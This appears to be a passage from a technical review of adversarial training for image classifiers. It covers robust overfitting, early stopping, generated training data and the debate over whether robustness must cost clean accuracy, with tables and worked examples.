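More training can make a network less robust. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the training set. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each SGD step, by 10 after 100 passes and again after 150. Robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first reduction. It then rose to 51.4% while robust error on the training images kept falling, which they called robust overfitting.

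The table compares the network at the end of training with the checkpoint (saved version) that had the lowest robust test error. All figures are percentages, and the attack was PGD.

| Dataset and training | Robust error, best → end | Clean error at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD, 8/255 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 8/255 | 43.2 → 51.4 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 8/255 | 45.0 → 50.6 | 15.9 → 15.0 |
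| CIFAR-10, PGD, ℓ2 limit of 128/255 | 28.4 → 31.1 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, 8/255 | 71.9 → 78.6 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, ℓ2 limit of 128/255 | 56.8 → 62.5 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
| ImageNet, PGD, 4/255 | 62.7 → 85.5 | 37.0 → 50.5 |

In the first five rows, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so someone who monitored only clean test accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. Rice and colleagues write that clean accuracy fell on CIFAR-100, but their figures show this only for the ℓ2 attack.

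The ImageNet result is less certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a published model, and its robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose. Over the last five passes, the standard deviation was about 9 points for robust error and about 14 for clean error.

Robust overfitting does not explain why robust networks make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 13.9% when it was most robust, before most of the overfitting, whereas ordinary wide residual networks have a clean error of about 5% or 6%. Stopping there also lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point compared with training to the end.

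Overfitting can also occur without a sudden cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a lower rate, robust error began to rise before the first cut. When Rice and colleagues lowered the rate more gradually on CIFAR-10, the error curves became smoother, but the networks still overfitted. None of them was as robust at its best point as the network trained with the sudden cut.

Larger networks also overfitted, but beyond a certain width, extra width lowered robust test error both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. More training raised that error, even though more capacity and more training both help a network fit adversarial training images.

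### Early stopping and the gains of newer methods

Early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out images instead of the final one, made plain PGD training about as robust as the methods that had supposedly improved on it. Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early and got a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES with the same network design and 20-step attack. Under their own slightly stronger attack, the figures were 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES.

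The TRADES result depended on stopping early, because its public code ends training one epoch after the first learning rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES training to completion, robust error rose to 50.6%, close to the 51.4% for PGD training. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage came from comparing a TRADES checkpoint near its best with a PGD-trained network that had already overfitted.

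Some later methods improve on early stopping. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 53.42% for the early-stopped PGD network and 56.17% for AWP, which adversarially alters the weights as well as the inputs, even though the AWP network was half as wide.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test results makes those results look slightly too good. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a ResNet-18. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

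Other common remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. With the best settings Rice and colleagues found, robust error was 55.2% with weight decay, 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out part of each image. They also added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, using an ordinary classifier to label them. Robust error then fluctuated strongly and averaged 47.1% over the last five passes, but the best checkpoint reached 40.2%. Combining this extra data with early stopping was the only approach that clearly improved on early stopping alone.

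Most of the robust errors remain even with early stopping. At its best checkpoint, the wide CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images, three times as many as without an attack. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that early stopping lowers variance but not bias.

### Memorising the neighbourhood of each training image

A network can resist every attack on its training images and classify clean test images well, yet still be easy to fool on new images. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, construct a classifier that does this. It starts from an ordinary classifier that is accurate but easy to fool, and overrides its answer near the training images:

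$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \delta \text{ of a training image } x_i\\ f_{\text{ordinary}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This classifier gives the right label to any image within δ of a training image, where δ is the attack limit, and leaves all other images to an ordinary classifier. No attack on a training image can succeed, because every permitted change stays within δ. A new photograph is hardly ever that close to a training image. At a limit of 8/255, it would have to match one to within 8/255 at each of its 3,072 values. The ordinary classifier therefore handles nearly all test images, so clean accuracy stays high and attacks on test images work as well as they do against the ordinary classifier alone.

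Li and Li prove that this kind of memorisation takes relatively few parameters. They assume that the inputs are bounded, that images of different classes are more than 2δ apart, and that a network of moderate size can classify clean images almost perfectly. Roughly *N* × *D* extra parameters are then enough for a ReLU network, given *N* training images with *D* values each, though fewer may also work. For CIFAR-10, *N* × *D* is about 154 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

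Li and Li show that being robust on new images can require far more parameters. For some data satisfying the same assumptions, the number must grow exponentially with *D*. They suggest that adversarial training may end in memorisation because memorisation requires much less capacity. But the exponential result is for worst-case data, and the proof doesn't show that photographs are like that.

The assumption about separate classes is reasonable for common image datasets, as Yang and colleagues found. The assumption of nearly perfect clean accuracy is harder to reconcile with real robust networks. The constructed classifier is exactly as accurate on new clean images as the ordinary one it contains, but real adversarially trained networks misclassify two or three times as many clean CIFAR-10 images as ordinary networks do. Adversarial training must therefore change a network's answers well beyond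 the immediate neighbourhoods of the training images.

### How training could lead to memorisation

Constructing a classifier shows that it exists but not that training will find it, so Li and Li also analyse training. They use a two-layer network and artificial images made of several patches. One patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker can almost eliminate the signal but cannot change the noise.

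Training then goes through three stages:

1. The network learns the signal well enough to classify clean images.
2. Learning of the signal nearly stops, because the attack removes most of it and a stronger response to what remains would barely help.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training image, which lets it recognise those images even under attack.

The memorised noise is useless for new images. In the limit of many dimensions, clean test error approaches zero, while robust test error is at least about 50%.

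These assumptions favour memorisation. A real attacker can change every pixel, including the background details that a network might have memorised. The attack in the theory is also unusually strong relative to the signal, and real networks keep a good deal of accuracy on attacked test images.

Li and Li's simulation makes low accuracy on attacked test images almost unavoidable. They trained on 20 artificial images and measured 98.5% accuracy on clean test images, 100% on attacked training images and 17.5% on attacked test images. But they set both the signal strength and the attack limit to 10, so the attacker could erase the signal completely. Images of the two classes then become indistinguishable, and no classifier could have an expected robust accuracy above 50% on new images. The simulation shows that training can memorise noise, but it doesn't show that a robust classifier was possible.

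*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that some very large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still have low robust test error, if the data are of good quality, the classes are well separated and the attack is suitably limited. Like Li and Li's construction, this result shows that such networks exist, but not whether training would find them.

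### Larger training radii and algorithmic stability

The robust gap tends to grow with the training radius. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) explains this through algorithmic stability, which describes how much the trained network depends on any single training image. Suppose someone replaces one training image with a new image *z* and retrains the network. Training is stable if the loss on *z* hardly changes, whereas a sharp drop means the network has learned something specific to *z* that it could not have learned from the other images.

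In symbols, training is stable to within *s* if

$$\mathbb E\big[h(A(S),z)-h(A(S^{i,z}),z)\big]\ \le\ s$$

for every position *i* in the training set. *S* is the original training set, *Sⁱ'ᶻ* is the set with *z* in place of image *i*, *A* turns a training set into a network, and *h* is the loss under the worst permitted attack. The average gap in adversarial loss between new images and training images is then also at most *s*.

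For the simplest case, in which the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, their bound has the form

$$\text{gap}\ \le\ 2\varepsilon L_z\,\alpha L\,T+\frac{R}{n}$$

*T* is the number of training steps, α is the step size and *n* is the number of training images. *L* limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, and *L_z* limits how fast the loss's gradient can change with the image. *R* stands for several terms that depend on the data, the starting point, the number of steps and ε.

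The term containing 2ε*L_z* arises because the attack depends on the network. Two networks trained on almost the same images may have nearly identical weights, but the worst change to the same photograph can differ between them. They then learn from different versions of it, and their weights can move further apart with every step. In ordinary training, ε is zero and this term disappears. For a fixed number of steps, adding training images does not reduce the term.

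This bound is only an upper limit, so its growth does not prove that the actual gap grows. It also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Wang, Liu and Gao give a bound for non-convex losses that also grows with ε, but it covers only a single pass through the data with steadily shrinking steps. Both bounds require smoothness that ReLU networks lack.

Experiments by Wang, Liu and Gao give more direct evidence. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet at radii from 0 to 8/255. The robust gap grew with the radius and was already large at 2/255. They describe a single ε for the attacks, so the test attack apparently strengthened with the training attack. The results therefore do not show how a larger training radius would affect the gap under a fixed test attack.

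The growth on Tiny-ImageNet contrasts with the results of Wen and colleagues, whose clean error gap shrank over the same range of radii. An important difference is that training error approached zero in Wang, Liu and Gao's demonstration of robust overfitting on Tiny-ImageNet, whereas Wen and colleagues' networks could not fit even the clean training images. Wang, Liu and Gao's networks probably fit more easily because they were trained for longer and without random cropping.

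The robust gap can grow while robustness improves. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the gap grew throughout training, but robust test accuracy also rose for the first 100 epochs and fell only after the first cut in the learning rate. Conversely, when Wang, Liu and Gao altered the CIFAR-100 images in advance to sabotage adversarial training, stronger sabotage narrowed the gap but lowered robust test accuracy.

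### Training with generated images

Large numbers of generated images can stop robust accuracy from falling late in training. Wang, Pang and colleagues generated images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. They trained a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 400 passes of 50,000 images each. When generated images were available, each pass used 35,000 of them and 15,000 original images. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

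| Generated images available | Average uses of each generated image | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37 | 45.29 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 | 48.85 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85 | 53.42 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 | 59.11 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 | 62.77 | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 | 63.50 | +0.15 |
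| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53 | 64.51 | −0.02 |

The late fall in test accuracy almost disappeared with 500,000 generated images. Each generated image then appeared only about 28 times during training, which gave the network fewer chances to memorise it. The original photographs also appeared less often, about 120 times each instead of 400, so the experiment does not separate the effect of new images from the effect of less repetition.

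With enough generated images, longer training became useful again. In a separate experiment with 20 million generated images, final robust accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 passes to 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, final robust accuracy was 44.58% after 800 passes.

The robust gap also narrowed, partly because the networks fitted the larger training sets less well. Training accuracy fell as test accuracy rose. Wang, Pang and colleagues put the final robust gap without generated images at nearly 60 points, but it could not have exceeded 53.53 points because final robust test accuracy was 46.47% under PGD.

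These results complicate the idea that CIFAR-10 is simply too small. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, so it added no information from other photographs. The limit that Schmidt and colleagues proved applies to any procedure that turns a set of examples into a classifier, including one that trains an image generator along the way. The original 50,000 images were therefore enough for the ten-point improvement in the best robust accuracy, which earlier training methods had failed to achieve. More real photographs may still help, as they did in Rice and colleagues' experiment.

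Lack of capacity cannot explain the original 54% either, because the same network reached 64.5% with generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues suspect, though, that capacity limited the gains beyond 500,000 images.

Closing the gap between training and test accuracy does not by itself make a network very robust. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) studied networks for which a calculation can prove that no permitted change to the input alters the answer. Training with one million generated images mostly eliminated the gap, as did 5 or 10 million, but the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 41.78% for changes of up to 8/255.

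In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call training on diffusion-generated images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. They also trained classifiers to imitate the diffusion model's internal features, which further improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Evidently, the classifiers had not learned everything useful in the diffusion model from its generated images alone.

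## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether robust networks have to make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary ones. Some argue that the best possible robust classifier is less accurate than the best possible ordinary one, so a gap in accuracy would remain even with unlimited training data. Others argue that a classifier can be both robust and fully accurate, and that the gap comes from small training sets or poor training methods. Both sides have proofs, which don't contradict each other because they start from different assumptions about the data. The answer for photographs therefore depends largely on which assumptions fit them.

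### A model with an unavoidable cost

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. An "image" is a list of *d* + 1 numbers, and its label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

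The first number is a strong feature. If *p* = 0.95, it agrees with the label 95% of the time. The others are weak features, each normally distributed with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1. With *d* = 10,000 and η = 3/√*d* = 0.03, the sign of each weak feature agrees with the label only 51.2% of the time.

Together, the weak features predict the label better than the strong one does. Their average has a mean of η*y* and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label 99.9% of the time.

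An attacker who can change every number by 2η can shift all the weak features against the label. This moves the mean of their average from η*y* to −η*y*, three standard deviations from zero on the wrong side, so the average usually indicates the wrong label. In the example, the shift is only 0.06, far too small to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an attack of 2η |
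|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

No cleverer combination of the features avoids the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, this upper bound on robust accuracy is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

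The limit arises because attacked inputs of one class resemble clean inputs of the other. Take an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature. The attack makes its weak features indicate −1, so it looks like a clean input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. Correct strong features are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

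Neither classifier in the table depends on a particular training set, so each has the same expected error on training and test data, which makes its error gap zero. The strong-feature classifier's test error is still 4.9 points higher than the averaging classifier's, and all of that difference comes from higher training error. On Tiny-ImageNet, most of the extra test error also came from higher training error.

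Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with a standard loss in this model, ordinary training with unlimited data gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, provided η is at least 4/√*d*. Adversarial training gives 95% for both.

It is less clear whether the attack is fair. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples as that paper defines them. The objection makes sense if an adversarial example has to keep its true label. For a typical attacked input, the weak features favour the wrong label by odds of about 66 million to one, while the strong feature favours the right label by only 19 to one. Anyone who knew how the data are generated would conclude that the input belonged to the other class. An attack of 8/255 rarely changes which class a person sees in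 a photograph, so the model applies to photographs only if their classes also differ in details that people overlook.

### Fragile features in photographs

Photographs do contain such details, and ordinary networks use them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

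$$\text{useful: } \mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Features that are useful but not robustly useful are fragile. To find out how much a network can learn from fragile features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, for example "cat".
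2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network in the ordinary way on such images only.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule, under which, for example, every dog becomes a cat.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy (%) |
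|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The new networks did far better than chance, so they must have learned faint patterns that the alterations added and that also occur in real photographs of the target class. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that relied on the visible dog would learn to label real dogs as cats. With random targets, the visible content is nearly useless but not harmful, though a little information about it can leak into the labels.

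Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that contained mainly the features a robust network uses. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images.

These results help explain why a robust network loses accuracy, since it has to give up patterns that an ordinary network uses. They do not show that the loss is unavoidable. The 63.3% measures how well fragile features work alone, but the loss depends on how much accuracy they add to robust features. If a cat's shape already identifies it, the classifier loses no accuracy by ignoring the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues point to settings, very similar to their theoretical one, in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it.

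Some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than fragile features in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". Fixing such a blind spot should not, in principle, reduce clean accuracy.

### How the cost depends on the attack limit

With unlimited data, the cost depends on how large the attack is and how noisy the different features are. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies networks that learn new tasks from labelled examples in their input, but part of the analysis applies to any classifier. The two classes follow bell curves around *μ* and −*μ* with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes the noise. The best classifiers are weighted sums of the features:

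$$w_{\text{ordinary}}=\Sigma^{-1}\mu\qquad\qquad w_{\text{robust}}=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

The number τ grows with the ℓ2 limit on the attack. Adding τ amounts to assuming that every feature is noisier than it is, which matters most for features with very little noise.

Suppose there are two features. The first has a mean of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the features are equally informative, but a small change can overwhelm the second one. With τ = 1, which corresponds to an ℓ2 limit of about 1.02, the formulas give these results:

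| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 and 20 | 99.8% | Nearly 0% |
| Robust | 1 and 0.2 | 97.9% | 84.1% |

The robust classifier almost ignores the second feature, which lowers its clean accuracy by about 2 points. More data would not help, because the formulas already use the exact values of *μ* and Σ. If the two features had been equally noisy, the two sets of weights would have been proportional to each other and the classifiers would have given the same answers. Kumano likewise finds that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

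The cost shrinks as the attack limit does. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the best robust classifier for two classes with the Bayes classifier, which always chooses the more probable class and so has the lowest possible clean error. The robust classifier's decision boundary may have any shape, whereas the Bayes boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes. Under this and some other conditions on the data, the distance between the two boundaries is at most

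$$C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ in general},\qquad C_1\,\varepsilon\ \text{ if the Bayes boundary is smooth}$$

within any bounded region. The classifiers can disagree only on images in a band of this width, where both classes are almost equally probable, so choosing the wrong side there adds little error.

Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier proofs for linear classifiers, including one by Nakkiran, who attributed the loss of accuracy to classifiers that are too simple. Their result doesn't give the size of the loss at a particular limit such as 8/255. Its constants depend on the data and usually grow with the number of dimensions. If ε is as large as the distance between the classes, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a bound for small ε doesn't guarantee that the loss will be small.

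The version for finite data is also far from practical. It guarantees the same accuracy if the number of training examples is at least about

$$\varepsilon^{-Cd}\qquad\text{with } C \text{ between } 3/2 \text{ and } 3$$

For a CIFAR image with 3,072 values and a limit of 8/255, even *C* = 3/2 gives a number with more than 6,900 digits. This many examples are sufficient but perhaps not necessary. Real photographs also have much more structure than the theorem assumes.

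### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues argue that photographs of different classes are far enough apart that robustness to the usual attacks need not reduce accuracy. For every training and test image in four datasets, they found the closest training image of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single pixel value.

| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Smallest training distance divided by attack limit |
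|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

A robust classifier needs images of different classes to be more than twice the attack limit apart, because an attacker could otherwise change an image from each class into the same image. All four datasets meet this condition once a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are set aside from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

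If the classes as a whole are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier must exist. The proof uses a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2*r* apart and the attacker may move an image by ε, where ε is less than *r*. If *x* is an image of class *y* and *x′* is the attacked version, then

$$\mathrm{dist}(x',\,\text{class } y)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{dist}(x',\,\text{any other class})\ge 2r-\varepsilon>\varepsilon$$

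With the CIFAR-10 training distances, an attacked image would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. The correct class would still be the nearest, so the attack would fail.

This classifier requires every possible image of each class, not just the training images, because the training image closest to a new photograph of a cat may well be of a dog. The proof therefore shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to learn it from 50,000 examples. Yang and colleagues also built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but only to demonstrate that a neural network can represent such a classifier.

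Separation is also a weak condition when data has many dimensions. Two CIFAR images are 0.212 apart if a single one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 on the 0–255 scale. Even photographs with random labels would meet it, as long as no two were nearly identical.

Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model overlap, unlike those in real datasets. But a sample from that model would look separated too. With 50,000 examples and *d* = 10,000, the closest two from different classes would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, about 70 times the attack limit of 0.06, because each pair has 10,000 features that could differ greatly by chance. The measured distances therefore cannot rule out the kind of overlap that makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements describe samples, but argue that close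 images from different classes must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

Human vision is arguably better evidence that accuracy and robustness can go together. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) note that the usual attacks are designed to be imperceptible, so people are both accurate and robust classifiers. But Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people are less accurate than neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a robust classifier can be about as accurate as a person, but the best ordinary network may be more accurate than that.

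### Robust fits that need more data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, adversarial training on a limited sample can fail to find it. This seems to happen in practice with the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that both the ordinary and the robust network classified all the clean training images correctly, and that the robust one also classified all the attacked ones correctly. The networks therefore had enough capacity to fit the training data, and the robust one lost about 8 points of clean test accuracy entirely because its gap between training and test error was larger, at 12.7 points instead of 4.8.

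To show how this can happen, Raghunathan and colleagues built a regression problem, where the task is to predict a number instead of a class. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers from 0 up to some maximum. The rest lie a small distance ε to either side of a whole number. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus some noise, so the true function looks like a staircase. An attacker may shift an input by ε, which never changes the correct output.

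A straight line fits the true function perfectly at the whole numbers, and ordinary training finds that line from only a few examples. Adversarial training also requires the fitted curve to be flat around each training input. This requirement is correct, since the true function is flat there, but it makes the fitted curve more complicated.

Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the fitted curve is a cubic spline, which bends as little as possible while passing through the points it has to fit. A straight line correctly predicts 10 for the input 10. A spline that fits the local steps correctly and is flat around 3 continues almost horizontally, so it misses the overall trend and predicts a value close to 3.

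In simulations, the robust fit had a higher test error than the ordinary one when the training set was small. The difference shrank as the training set grew, because the sample eventually included every whole number and no steps had to be guessed. With enough data, the robust fit had the lower test error, since it also predicted the correct output for the rare inputs between whole numbers. The loss is convex, so training can find the best solution in every case, and poor optimisation does not explain the robust fit's higher error on small training sets.

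The loss of accuracy depends on the robust fit being more complicated than the ordinary one. When Raghunathan and colleagues changed the staircase to a flat line, adversarial training lowered test error at every sample size. It also helped on MNIST, especially with few training images.

They then trained ordinary and robust networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 at several training radii. The difference in clean test error shrank as the number of training images increased, as in the staircase problem. They conclude that enough data should eliminate it. The measurements don't establish this, because the difference was still about 8 points for the networks trained on all 50,000 images and could level off above zero with more data.

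### How correct extra examples can add error

Raghunathan and colleagues later proved that correct, noiseless extra examples can raise clean error even in linear regression. In an example from their 2020 paper, the learner has to find three true weights, *θ** = (*θ*₁, *θ*₂, *θ*₃), and it chooses the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that fit the data.

If the true weights include *θ*₁ = 1 and *θ*₂ = 0, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), the data determine only the third weight, so the learner sets the other two to zero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, means the first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest solution is 0.5 for each. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong.

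The effect on clean error depends on how much each input varies. If the second input has a variance of 9, the first a variance of 1, and both a mean of zero, the errors are

$$\text{without the extra example: } 1\times1^2+9\times0^2=1$$

$$\text{with it: } 1\times0.5^2+9\times0.5^2=2.5$$

The general formula separates the benefit of an extra example from its possible harm:

$$\text{error without}-\text{error with}\;=\;v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

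Here *v* is the part of the true weights that the extra data reveal, and *w* is the part that remains unknown. Σ now describes how the inputs vary. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, the two terms are 2.5 and −4, so the extra input raises the error by 1.5.

Raghunathan and colleagues also show that extra examples cannot do harm if the inputs vary equally in every direction, because the learner's bias towards short weights then suits the data. The same holds if the training data and the extra examples together determine all the weights, which leaves *w* at zero, so in this setting the harm disappears with enough data.

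These examples use linear models with a squared loss, and a deep network has no such simple rule for choosing among the solutions that fit its training set. But they show that adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. This happens when training favours certain solutions and the extra constraints push it towards a less accurate one.

### When more data widens the difference

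Chen and colleagues proved almost the opposite for some simple classifiers, namely that more data can make a robust model fall further behind an ordinary one. Their inputs follow bell curves whose mean for feature *j* is +*μⱼ* in one class and −*μⱼ* in the other. The loss is minus the score for the correct class, and no weight may exceed a fixed size *W*. The best weights on a training set then depend only on *mⱼ*, the average of feature *j* multiplied by the label:

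$$w_j^{\text{ordinary}}=W\,\mathrm{sign}(m_j)\qquad\qquad w_j^{\text{robust}}=\begin{cases}W\,\mathrm{sign}(m_j)&\text{if } |m_j|>\varepsilon\\ 0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The robust classifier drops any feature whose average *mⱼ* is smaller than the attack limit. With only a few examples, noise pushes most averages above that limit, so both classifiers use nearly the same features. As the sample grows, *mⱼ* settles near its true value *μⱼ*, so the ordinary classifier gets the sign right more often, while the robust one starts to drop features.

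If *μⱼ* is larger than ε, the average eventually exceeds the limit almost every time and the two classifiers agree again, so the difference in loss first grows, then shrinks to zero. If *μⱼ* is smaller than ε for every feature, the robust classifier eventually drops them all, and the difference grows towards a fixed value.

The growing stage can be long when the features are weak. If every feature has the same mean *μ* and standard deviation σ, and *μ* is larger than ε, it lasts at least until the number of training examples reaches

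$$\max\left\{\tfrac32,\ 2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\right\}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

With a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, this is about 1,700 examples when the attack limit is half the mean and 6,700 when it is 95% of the mean. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for features that take only two values.

The apparent conflict with the staircase problem comes mostly from differences between the attacks. In the staircase problem, the attack never changes the correct output, so ordinary and robust training lead to the same function with unlimited data. The same is true in the model of Chen and colleagues when the attack is weak. But a strong attack moves the average input of one class past the midpoint between the classes, much as the attack of Tsipras and colleagues does with the weak features.

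Chen and colleagues also tested linear regression with a single input. When the inputs followed a bell curve, the difference kept growing as the training set grew to 20 examples, even at a limit of 0.05. In linear regression the correct output changes with the input, so any attacked input that keeps its old output is a slightly wrong training example. With whole-number inputs averaging 6, the difference shrank at limits up to 6 and grew at larger ones.

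The measure of performance also matters, because a growing difference in loss need not mean a growing difference in mistakes. Under the loss that Chen and colleagues use for classification, dropping a useful feature lowers the score and so raises the loss, even if the answer stays correct.

Experiments on real images have not settled whether robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, particularly on MNIST, but reduced it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank with more images, and attribute the different MNIST result to a better starting point for training. Both sets of results could fit a loss that first grows and then shrinks as images are added, as in Chen and colleagues' weak-attack case, if they come from different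 parts of the curve, but neither group tested this.

### Telling the explanations apart

The proposed explanations differ in what they predict for clean training error, the error gap and the effect of more data.

| Explanation of the accuracy cost | Clean training error | Error gap | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some accuracy depends on fragile features | Rises, unless the network memorises its training set | Changes little, unless the network memorises | Part of the cost remains |
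| The network is too simple for a robust boundary | Rises | Usually shrinks | The cost remains until the network is larger |
| The robust fit is more complicated and the sample too small | Can stay near zero | Grows | The cost eventually shrinks |
| Training methods choose poor solutions | Can stay near zero | Grows | Depends on the method |

The last two explanations best fit the CIFAR-10 networks that had no training errors and large error gaps. The first two seem to fit Tiny-ImageNet better, since training error rose there and the gap shrank. The main cause of the lost accuracy may well differ between datasets, and several causes can operate at once.

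Low training error does not rule out that test accuracy depends on fragile features. A large network can memorise the training images that it cannot classify from robust features alone, so losing the fragile features raises only its test error. In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, a network could memorise the 5% of training examples whose strong feature is wrong and still misclassify about 5% of new examples.

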